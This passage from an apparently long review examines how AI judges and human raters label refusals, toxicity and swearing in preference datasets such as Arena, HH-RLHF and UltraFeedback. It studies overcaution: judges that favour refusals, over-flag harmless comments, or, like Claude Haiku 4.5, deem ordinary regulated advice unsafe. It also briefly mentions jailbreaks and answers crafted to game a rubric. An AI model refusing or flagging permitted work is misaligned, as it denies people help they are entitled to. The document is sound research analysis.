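| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM participants | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% |
| | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 46% |

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature in the Arena data, and it counted against a response. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, by contrast, preferred the answer that did not engage when a request was violent or illegal. They did not favor evasive answers in general, though, since they marked down deflection by just as much. PRISM participants disliked both models that would not discuss a controversial topic and models that took sides.

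At least some Arena users preferred sexual content for itself, not only because they disliked refusals. An answer can avoid such content without refusing, for example by ending a requested love scene at the bedroom door. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused (8.8% of the data), the 14-point effect did not change.

That check also helps explain why refusals seem to do better here than in Pasch's study. The refusal feature was active in 16% of the Arena pairs, nearly twice the share with an explicit refusal, so it must include milder differences, such as a reluctant answer paired with an eager one. Users presumably mind those less.

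One likely reason the groups differ so much is that they had different instructions. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were paid and had to consider harm, while Arena users can vote for whatever they like. Arena users also vote on their own requests, so someone who has just asked for an explicit story wants to read one and gets nothing from a refusal. The same person, if hired to compare the two answers for harmlessness, might well choose the refusal. Movva and colleagues also point out that their figures are correlations, so the labellers may have been reacting to something other than the named feature.

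A judge that accepts more refusals than Arena users do may be closer to the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, so it isn't necessarily stricter than people in general. None of these studies tested GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the HH-RLHF pairs. The differences between these groups of people also matter to developers who train on several datasets at once, because training on one group's labels can encourage responses that training on another's discourages.

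### Is the judge too cautious, or are the voters too permissive?

The basic finding could mean that AI judges are over-cautious and reward refusals that no sensible person would want, or that they are right to reward the refusals and Arena users are voting for unsafe answers. Pasch deliberately takes no side. A refusal can be right even if users find it preachy or evasive, for example when the user might be a child.

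An independent judgment of each request would settle the matter, but Pasch's data does not include one. The classifier sorted refusals by the reason they gave, even if the reason was bad. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because violence is wrong has given an ethical refusal, and so has a model that refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour. A judge should prefer only the second refusal to an answer.

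Results from newer judges help a little in deciding whether voters are too permissive or judges too cautious, because they separate harmful requests from merely sensitive ones. GPT-5.1 disagreed with people mainly on the harmful requests and stayed close to them on the sensitive ones. A judge that can tell the difference should behave roughly this way, and the pattern fits the view that the voters are too permissive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with people on both, so over-caution is a more plausible explanation for at least part of its gap. This argument is much weaker if GPT-5.1's descriptions of the features are unreliable.

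Movva and colleagues think that many of the Arena votes are unsafe. They looked at the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and found that users almost always chose the answer that complied, however toxic it was. Some refusals in their examples are easier to defend than others. In one example, the user wanted a script that dwelt on the bodily functions of a cartoon character who is a minor, and one model declined, which is easy to defend. In another, the user wanted an interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she has eaten the other passengers. That is black comedy, and a publisher would probably side with the voter. The team were confident enough in their reading to reverse the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs before training a reward model.

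Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested directly whether people's reactions depend on harm in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). They showed 480 American participants neutral-sounding requests, each paired with a benign or malicious motive. For instance, someone requesting classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The participants then read an answer and rated it on several scales, including how helpful and how ethically appropriate it was.

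The motive made almost no difference to people's ratings. They liked full answers best even when playing someone with bad intentions, and their ratings, even of ethical appropriateness, depended mostly on whether the answer met their expectations. If Arena users behave the same way, their votes are strong evidence of whether people got what they wanted but very weak evidence about harm.

The experiment has limits. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in it. The researchers had also screened the answers for harmful content, so the participants saw only harmless ones. Someone who rates a harmless list of jokes as appropriate, even for a user with a nasty plan, might not approve of instructions for a crime.

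Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge on the same kinds of answers. When the request sounded innocent but came with a malicious motive, most of these AI scorers switched from favouring full answers to favouring refusals. Their rankings reflected harm where the participants' did not. The scorers were less consistent when the request itself sounded harmful. Two reward models then ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

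Votes may also exaggerate how much refusals bother people in practice. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used two large collections of real conversations to compare what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, he estimated that a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect for the rest. Users of one model even seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, but only because some of them kept retrying the refused request.

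The evidence that Arena votes are a poor standard for harmlessness is stronger than the evidence that AI judges are too cautious, and a judge can disagree with those votes and be right. But AI judges do seem to undervalue responses that fall between answering and refusing. Zheng and colleagues included partial answers, which gave general information but left out details that someone could act on. Participants liked these best of all the alternatives to a full answer. Compared with a full answer, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The reward models and GPT-4o often ranked partial answers last, and when the motive was malicious, several ranked the flat refusal first.

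## Swearing, slurs and hostile language in single texts

A preference label combines a judge's reaction to harmful wording with its reaction to everything else that differs between two answers. Some researchers avoid this by showing a labeller one text at a time and asking whether it is hateful, toxic or unsafe. These labels don't show which of two answers the labeller would prefer, because a judge can call an answer rude and still choose it for being correct. But they make it much easier to see which labellers are stricter about which kinds of text.

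These studies test two kinds of automated labeller. Toxicity classifiers, such as Google's Perspective, are trained only to score texts for toxicity. General language models answer a written question about the text, as an AI judge does. A classifier's mistakes are therefore only indirect evidence about AI judges.

### Hate speech written by language models

HateBench, a test from 2025, measures how well automated detectors recognise hate speech written by language models. Its makers had six models write about 34 identity groups, including religions, nationalities and disabilities, and people labelled the results as hate or not. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with some newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They had too many new texts to label by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini label them. They checked its labels against human labels on the original texts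 and on 900 of the new ones.

| | Original texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | 7,838 | 900 |
| Same label | 6,772 (86.4%) | 788 (87.6%) |
| People said not hate, GPT-5-mini said hate | 748 | 58 |
| People said hate, GPT-5-mini said not hate | 270 | 19 |
| Other mismatches | 48 | 35 |

The other mismatches involve a "not applicable" label, meant for refusals.

In both sets, GPT-5-mini over-flagged about three times as often as it missed hate. The mix of hateful and non-hateful texts doesn't explain this, because the error rates also differ. In the original set, it flagged 18% of the roughly 4,200 texts that people had cleared and cleared 7% of the roughly 3,600 they had called hateful. Overall agreement is still good. The counts for the original set give a kappa of about 0.74, leaving out the "not applicable" labels.

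TweetHate, the best of the older classifiers on the original texts, was about as accurate as GPT-5-mini but over-flagged less often. People agreed with 89% of its hate labels, compared with 82% of GPT-5-mini's.

It is harder to say whether swearing caused the over-flagging, because the counts don't show how many of the 748 texts contain it. Becker and colleagues noticed that models often produced swearing when a "jailbreak" prompt had bypassed their safety rules, even in texts that were not hateful, and expected this to mislead detectors. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and people could easily disagree about whether a garbled rant is hateful. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 29% of the texts by OPT, a small and old model, but on only 6% of those by GPT-3.5.

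### The word "you" in news comments

A language model can also over-flag texts that contain no rude words. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had labelled each one without seeing the comment it replied to. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold.

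The table shows how often different labellers flagged the remaining, non-toxic comments, depending on how many times words like "you" and "your" occurred.

| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify (a toxicity classifier) | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

For the human figure, they picked one of a comment's raters at random and compared that person with the majority of the others.

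Detoxify's figures are low partly because the researchers set it to flag only as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments and Sonnet 27%. When the researchers also set seven language models to flag at the crowd's rate, the models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more of these words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, and the other classifiers' ratios were 2.4 or lower. The single human rater's ratio was about 1.7.

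In a 5% sample of the comments, Haiku failed to flag 35% of those the crowd called toxic, so it isn't simply stricter than the crowd.

Among comments that no rater found toxic or insulting, Haiku flagged 8% of those with no "you" and 43% of those with four or more. This makes it less likely that comments that say "you" a lot are really ruder in ways that a hurried crowd rater misses. Longer comments have more room for both "you" and insults, but length doesn't explain the pattern, which also holds among comments of similar length.

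To test whether the word "you" itself affected Haiku's labels, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them", "your" to "their" and so on, and had Haiku label both versions. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". After the rewrite, the share of non-toxic comments that Haiku flagged fell by 4.8 percentage points for comments with one second-person word and by 12 points for those with four or more. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the share by about 5 points.

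So the pronouns cause some of the over-flagging, but not most of it. The gap between comments with no "you" and those with four or more is 39 points, and the rewrite closes only about a third of it. The rest presumably comes from things that go with addressing someone, such as disagreeing with them.

Yue and Vance instead measure how toxicity changes as a conversation gets deeper. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points by the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points by Haiku's. Haiku flags more of the deep replies because they contain "you" more often. Yue and Vance report that the rewrite removes two thirds of this false rise.

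Haiku looks quite reasonable in some of the examples. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but Haiku did, and many people would agree. An insult is arguably worse when it is aimed at the reader, so a labeller should perhaps react to "you" a little. But that can't justify a different verdict on a comment that recommends an article.

Haiku's false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when it could see the parent comment (the one a reply answers), although this context might be expected to help because "you" is normal in a reply. By contrast, human raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% of a subset of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

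The pronouns explain less of the false rise when Haiku sees the parent comment as well as the reply. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of non-toxic replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth or deeper. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments lowered these figures only to 30% and 41%. Haiku seems to treat the back-and-forth itself as a sign of hostility, and the parent comment makes it easier to see.

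Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false rise somewhat larger. Letting it reason at length before answering increased the rise much more, from 1.24 to 2.07 points per level.

Yue and Vance did not find the bias in chatbot dialogues, which is their most important result for preference data. They tested Haiku on 78,874 turns of conversation between people and chatbots, where more than half of the safe turns address the other party. Haiku flagged safe turns with a "you" no more often than those without one, although it did flag turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. The bias did appear on Reddit, Wikipedia talk pages and the social network Gab, though it was weaker there than in the news comments when Haiku had to apply each forum's own standard.

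The bias therefore seems to concern arguments between people. Advice from a chat model often uses phrases like "you could write to your landlord", and there is no good evidence that AI judges penalize such phrases. Even if judges did, both answers in a pair usually address the user, so much of the effect would cancel out.

### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

A high kappa would not have ruled out a bias like this. Yue and Vance prove that labels with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65 in the same comments. Kappa reflects how many errors there are but not where in the conversations they occur, which also affects the trend.

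The textbook correction for a labeller's errors makes the false trend larger here. It divides the trend by the share of toxic comments the labeller flags minus the share of non-toxic comments it flags. For Haiku, that difference is about 0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46, so the correction turns the false rise of 0.93 into one of 2.02. The correction works only if errors are equally common at every depth.

Their own method, Threadsafe, has people label some of the comments and uses these labels to correct the model's. Suppose a model's predictions add up to 200 toxic comments out of 1,000. People label 100 comments picked at random. The model's predictions for these add up to 20, but people find only 8 toxic. The model has overcounted by 12 in a tenth of the comments, so it has probably overcounted by about 120 overall, and the corrected total is 80.

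The general formula lets some comments have a higher chance of selection than others:

corrected total = Σ bᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum covers all comments, and the second covers only those that people labelled. pᵢ is the predicted probability that comment i is toxic, Zᵢ is its human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), and πᵢ is the chance that it was selected for labelling. The weight bᵢ is 1 for a simple count. For a trend, the weight is larger for comments that affect the trend more, such as very deep replies.

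If a comment had a one-in-twenty chance of selection, the formula multiplies its error by twenty, because that comment represents about twenty comments. The second sum exactly cancels the errors in the first when averaged over all possible samples. This is true however bad the predictions are, although bad predictions make the estimate less precise.

Threadsafe starts with a small sample of human labels and trains a simple model on them to predict the rest. It then picks more comments in four waves, favouring heavily weighted comments whose labels are hard to predict. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the margins of error were about a quarter smaller than those of an earlier method that used the same predictions but sampled comments uniformly.

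The method corrects totals and trends rather than individual labels, so a developer can't use it to clean up preference pairs before training. It also treats the human labels as correct. But a researcher could use a similar method to estimate how often people would reject the more profane answer in an AI-labelled dataset like UltraFeedback, without paying people to label all of it.

### Insults without rude words

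Automated labellers can also be too lenient, especially when a remark demeans someone in ordinary or even friendly language. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments, which demean disabled people, and 25 non-ableist ones. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the comments' toxicity out of ten, and compared these ratings with those of three classifiers and four language models, all now old.

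| Labeller | Kind | Average toxicity of the ableist comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | Human | 7.07 |
| Non-disabled people | Human | 6.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | Language model | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Language model | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 6.28 |
| Gemini Flash | Language model | 5.32 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Classifier | 4.03 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | Classifier | 3.39 |
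| Perspective | Classifier | 3.34 |

The classifiers were much too lenient by either group's standard. The three language models other than Llama rated the comments significantly lower than disabled people did. But Llama, Claude and GPT-4 all gave higher averages than the non-disabled raters, so whether they count as lenient depends on which group they are compared with. A developer who hired an ordinary crowd to label the same comments would probably have got labels no stricter than those three models'.

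The language models and disabled people gave similar toxicity ratings to openly hateful comments, but the models were more lenient on implicit ones, such as backhanded compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. This is one of the largest gaps in the study, and each average comes from only a handful of people because nobody rated more than ten comments.

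Claude rated the comments as more ableist than the disabled raters did, with an average of 8.23 against their 7.15, but it treated ableism as less toxic than they did. The human raters had definitions of both terms, which the models lacked, so part of the apparent leniency may come from a different understanding of the word "toxic".

The models could also be too strict. One comment said, in capital letters, that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Both models seem to have mistaken a mention of the slur for a use of it.

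de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, found a similar mixture of errors in 28 languages. Professional translators adapted about a thousand toxic English prompts to each language and its culture. For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 prompts that would offend native speakers without any profanity. People then rated the texts for eight kinds of harm, and so did ten models from 2024 or earlier.

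The models were fairly good at detecting violence, sexual content and insults, but much worse at bias, attacks on people's identity and microaggressions, which are small everyday slights. The human raters agreed with one another to about the same degree in every category, so vagueness alone does not explain why the models did worse on the subtle ones.

Overall, though, the models tended to score texts as more harmful than people did. On a three-point scale, they mostly chose "absent" or "explicit" and seldom the middle score, which suited texts that were harmful only in context. One small model, Gemma 2B, flagged about 40% of texts that people had written specifically to be harmless.

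By contrast, a word list flagged almost none of the harmless texts but only 24% of the toxic prompts. Azure's classifier matched people's labels more often than any of the language models did, but it covers only four of the eight harms. On those four, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people better than Azure's classifier did after correcting for chance.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes microaggressions, sarcasm and condescension as harder to detect than slurs and profanity, but the work it cites for this is from 2022 and 2023, and current models may do better.

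### Reclaimed slurs and friendly swearing

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. The wording can be identical to an insult, so a labeller has to guess who is speaking and why. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators called 15.5% of texts with slurs against queer people harmful when they assumed the writer belonged to the group, and 82.4% when they assumed the writer did not. The models in the study flagged most reclaimed uses as harmful.

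Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and members of the targeted groups had labelled each use as reclaimed or not. The models agreed poorly with the majority label, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and neither kind was consistently better. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use, though it was designed to judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

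Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved but also became more lenient towards real insults.

These kappas are hard to interpret because the people disagreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the posts, measured how well members of each group agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against gay people and −0.03 for the one against Black people.

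Chance and Chang found that the systems did worst on the slur against Black people, and they see this as an unfair burden on Black users. They may be right, but their kappas are weak evidence of such a burden. The six people who labelled those posts agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance, so no system could have matched them well.

Perspective's scores give better evidence of unequal treatment. The annotators also said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Perspective in effect scores posts with the slur against Black people as if outsiders had written them. Its scores for these posts differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.14 on average if the author was an outsider, but by 0.42 if the author was Black.

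That assumption is often reasonable for a chat model's answers, because the model doesn't belong to any of these groups. Over-flagging is a bigger problem when the answer quotes the user or contains dialogue for a character.

The evidence on friendly swearing is older and more limited. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as one in which someone celebrates a new job. Perspective classified all 18 as toxic. They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few examples to learn from, and it classified 15 as toxic.

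They also wrote many toxic sentences in polite language, including sexual harassment phrased as compliments. Across the whole test, Perspective caught only 5% of the toxic examples and GPT-3 caught 52%. So GPT-3 was far better at recognising polite hostility, but only slightly better at ignoring harmless swearing.

These figures don't show how often either system makes such mistakes in practice. The researchers designed the sentences to expose Perspective's weaknesses, and the "human" ratings were their own. GPT-3 is also much less capable than current models.

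### How closely can any labeller match people?

No judge can agree with every rater when raters disagree with each other, so it helps to know how well one person's labels match a crowd's. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the DICES dataset, in which 112 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. They calculated how strongly each labeller's ratings correlated with the share of the 112 people who called a conversation unsafe, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

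| Labeller | Correlation with the average of 112 people |
|---|---|
| Median human rater | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| Average of three random raters | 0.72 |

GPT-4 therefore matched the crowd better than most individuals did. If an AI judge disagrees with a single human rater, as often happens in preference data with only one human label per pair, the judge may well be closer to what most people think.

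However, the crowd's average is very stable. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. Noise in the human ratings therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4's disagreements with the average, and averaging three people's ratings would have clearly improved on GPT-4. These results are from 2024, and current models may do better.

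The disagreements went in both directions. GPT-4 called 21 conversations unsafe that most people considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement that people didn't mind, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark instead of condemning it.

GPT-4 was more lenient than people in 27 other conversations. In 17 of these, the user asked for medical, legal, financial or relationship advice and the chatbot said something innocuous, such as recommending honest communication. Most raters still called this unsafe. Their objection to such bland advice is hard to explain unless their instructions discouraged it, but the full DICES instructions have not been published.

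## What the rubric tells the judge to reward

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback under different instructions from those Anthropic's crowdworkers had for HH-RLHF. If GPT-4 wasn't told to consider harm, it had no particular reason to reject answers with harmful words, and the reversed word counts would be weak evidence that AI judges and people have different preferences.

### UltraFeedback's four ratings

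Cui and colleagues print the instructions for one of GPT-4's four ratings, instruction-following. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a newer project that builds preference data in a similar way, prints versions of all four, taken from UltraFeedback.

| Rating | Lowest score (1) | Highest score (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | "No alignment" with the request | Meets all its requirements |
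| Truthfulness | "Completely Hallucinated" | Contains nothing made up |
| Honesty | Confident but entirely wrong | Correct and confident, or precise about its own doubts |
| Helpfulness | "Severely Incorrect" | "Outstandingly Helpful" |

None of the four ratings mentions harm, toxicity, politeness or swearing. The instruction-following rating covers style, but only where the user asked for a particular style. A judge should therefore mark down swearing in a letter that the user wanted to be formal, but not in ordinary advice.

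A judge that followed these scales literally would favour harmful answers to harmful requests. If someone asked how to forge a relative's signature, an accurate guide would get 5 on every rating. A refusal would get about 1 for instruction-following, and the honesty scale gives 3 to an answer that "declines", the same as "I don't know".

The overall scores, which the first version of the dataset uses, came from a different prompt that doesn't mention harm either. GPT-4 had to act as a teacher, comment on the answer and score it from 1 to 10, considering the same four qualities. Its suggestions were not supposed to "introduce new requirements that are not mentioned in the instructions", meaning the user's instructions. Few users tell a chat model not to swear, so a reasonable reading of this rule is that GPT-4 shouldn't bring up swearing.

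Some models may have been told to be harmless when they wrote their answers. To make the answers more varied, Cui and colleagues gave the models short prompts about honesty, truthfulness or helpfulness. The *principles* list in Argilla's software contains these prompts and eleven about harmlessness, including one that tells the model to stay polite and respectful. Cui and colleagues show no examples of harmlessness prompts. If any models did receive them, the judge had no instructions to reward those models for being harmless.

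### What HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose

Anthropic collected two separate sets of labels for HH-RLHF, one for helpfulness and one for harm, so the crowdworkers comparing replies did not have to weigh one against the other (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the *more harmful* reply. For training, Anthropic treated that reply as the worse one, so it appears in the data as "rejected".

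Bai and colleagues invited red-teamers either to get help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or to make the model use toxic language. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the instructions were to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Someone who has just coaxed a model into swearing will probably select the reply that swears. That reply then counts as the rejected answer, so the task itself makes harmful words more likely to appear in rejected answers.

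The crowdworkers mostly used their own intuitions about what was harmful. Anthropic sent some of them a list of suggestions, two of which involved swearing. One was to test harmlessness by trying to trick the model with "Here's a list of curse words, what comes next?", and the other was to test helpfulness by asking it to turn an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one. Anthropic also suggested treating factual errors as harmful, so some of the "more harmful" replies may only have been wrong.

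Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming, so nearly three quarters of the labels had no explicit harm criterion, much like UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers seem to have had fairly similar preferences on the helpfulness pairs. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it picked the crowdworkers' choice in 66.7% of these pairs. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a sample of the data.

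This division allows a test that needs no new labels, which is to count the harmful words in the helpfulness and red-teaming pairs separately. Chosen answers contain 44% of the harmful words in HH-RLHF as a whole. If they contain 50% of those in the helpfulness pairs, and half of all the harmful words are in the red-teaming pairs, they should contain about 38% of those in the red-teaming pairs. But if the figure for the helpfulness pairs is also 44%, the crowdworkers tended to reject these words even when nobody had asked them about harm, and GPT-4's missing criterion would explain much less. Hauptvogel and colleagues' counts do not separate the two parts.

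There is good evidence that the choice of criterion can reverse a label. Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness labels and tested them on the other set, where they did much worse than chance. When a user wants help with a robbery, the reply a helpfulness model prefers is usually the one a red-teamer would mark as harmful. The two sets also have different prompts, so the criterion wasn't the only difference between them. The result is also probably more about harmful content than harmful wording.

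### Anthropic's principles for an AI judge

*Constitutional AI* (2022) gives the AI judge the harm criterion that UltraFeedback lacks. The paper lists 16 principles for comparing two answers, and the judge sees only one of them at a time. None mentions swearing, but several would count against it. For example, the judge should choose the answer that is:

- "less harmful, more age-appropriate, and more family-friendly"
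- "polite, pleasant, and least likely to offend a socially-aware audience"
- written in the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner"

Six of the 16 principles reward a polite, friendly or family-friendly manner. Two of those six, including the last one above, don't mention harm, so a judge that applied them would reject swearing as bad manners. Other principles concern content, such as whether an answer encourages illegal or immoral activity, and a friendly swear word shouldn't affect those judgments. Three principles also penalize answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending, which could favor a blunt answer over one that lectures.

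Anthropic's list of principles treats swearing as a matter of style in some places and as a possible harm in others. The BingoGuard scale always treats ordinary swear words as a low level of harm. Anthropic's researchers picked their principles in "a fairly ad hoc manner" for a 2022 experiment, so the list is not a guide to how the company's current models should treat swearing.

Changing the principle can also change the verdict on nearly identical text. In another stage of the same method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers under similar principles. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and after one rewrite the answer condemns theft and suggests food banks. In its next critique, the model calls this answer "perfect". In a later one, it writes that the answer should discourage the crime more strongly, and in the last, that discussing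 illegality "may be too intense for young children".

The last objection presumably came from a principle about suitability for children. But the paper acknowledges that the critiques are often inaccurate, so the principles may not explain all of the variation.

### One pair under different rubrics

Suppose a user asks, "Why does my bike chain slip when I pedal hard?" Two models answer:

- **Answer A:** "Annoying as hell, isn't it? The chain is probably worn. Measure it with a chain checker, and if it has stretched by more than 0.75%, replace the damn thing."
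- **Answer B:** "There are many possible reasons for this. A bicycle shop may be able to help you."

A judge that followed each rubric literally would probably label the pair like this:

| Rubric | Chosen answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's four ratings | A | It answers the question and gives more information |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness task | A | It is more helpful |
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming task | B | A is more offensive, so it becomes the rejected answer |
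| Constitutional AI, principle on illegal or immoral activity | Either | Neither answer encourages any |
| Constitutional AI, family-friendly principle | B | A swears |

The answers and the judge are the same throughout, but the label changes with the rubric.

Adding harm to UltraFeedback's rubric would not necessarily change this label, though. Suppose the judge gives A a 5 on all four ratings, and gives B a 5 for truthfulness and honesty but a 3 for the other two. A averages 5 and B averages 4. If the judge also rates harmlessness, and gives A a 4 because of the swearing and B a 5, A still wins by 4.8 to 4.2. Even if A gets a 1 for harmlessness, the lowest possible mark, the two answers only tie at 4.2.

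If harmlessness is one of five ratings averaged to choose the better answer, it can reverse the label only when the difference in harmlessness is larger than the winner's total lead on the other four. Melikidze and colleagues selected pairs by UltraFeedback's method, using the same prompts but newer models. The chosen answers scored 4.75 out of 5 on average and the rejected ones 3.81. If these scores are means of the four ratings, the average lead is about 3.75 points in total. In a pair with that lead, the label would reverse only if the chosen answer scored 1 for harmlessness and the rejected one scored 5.

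Closer pairs would be easier to reverse, but few judges would give a 1 for swearing alone. Developers who want harm to matter may therefore need a separate rule, such as never choosing an answer that helps with a crime, however informative it is.

### How closely judges follow a rubric

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat one model with two different rubrics as two judges. They also tried to recover rubrics from existing labels in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For each of 1,000 pairs per dataset, a model listed 5 to 15 differences between the two answers. A program then merged similar items until about 20 criteria remained.

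Judges that used these recovered rubrics matched the datasets' labels on 65.0% of new answer pairs. Some criteria, such as length, often distinguished the two answers but didn't reliably favour the chosen one. Dropping these criteria raised agreement to 68.6%. The rubric affects the labels, but even judges using a rubric derived from a dataset's own labels disagreed with almost a third of them.

A judge can also apply a criterion without enforcing its purpose. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. In 46.4% of attempts, the judge gave a high score and a separate model confirmed the violation. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%. The rewrites could cap an answer's score or prevent a strength from making up for a serious fault, and UltraFeedback would need this kind of rule for harm. The results suggest that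 such a rule would help but not solve the problem.

Different judges may also read the same rubric differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges from 2024 and 2025 to sort requests into safe, unsafe and "dual-use", meaning someone could use the answer for good or harm. For requests about violence and crime, no judge called more than about 7% safe. For requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share called safe ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama.

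The judges also rated answers to these requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labeling most answers about regulated advice and automated decisions unsafe, because it treated such advice as unsafe for a language model to give. Adding a harm criterion would therefore not make all judges assign the same labels. Swearing in otherwise good advice is likely to be an unclear case unless the rubric mentions it.

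*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this room for interpretation "alignment discretion". It compares labellers to judges in court, who must apply broad principles to particular cases and decide which principle matters more when two conflict. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating, and the preferred answer depends on whether the labeller cares most about accuracy, referring the user to a doctor or not causing alarm. In the bicycle example, A is more helpful and B is more polite, so a rubric that lists both qualities without ranking them permits either label.

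Unlike a court's rulings, which are open to review and build up precedents slowly, a labeller's choices usually go unreviewed, and training can spread them to millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and concluded that human labellers often used it arbitrarily. That seems a little harsh for HH-RLHF, because its crowdworkers were following their own intuitions rather than a list of principles. They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, used their discretion quite differently from the human labellers, while reward models trained on the human labels came much closer to them.

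Two judges can disagree because they see different things in the answers, or because they see the same things but care about them to different degrees. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these causes. They asked 21 AI judges to choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. Separately, the judges compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmfulness. The researchers then fitted this model for each judge:

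P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, according to the judge, and each w is the weight of that attribute in the judge's choices. The constant b accounts for any general tendency to favour one position, and σ is the same function as before.

For the bicycle pair, let d be 1 if A has more of an attribute and −1 if B does. A is more detailed and B is more polite, so d is 1 for detail and −1 for politeness. Ignoring everything else, a judge with a weight of 2 for detail and 0.5 for politeness chooses A with probability σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%. With the weights swapped, the probability is 18%. The two judges usually choose different answers, even though they agree about which is more detailed and which is more polite.

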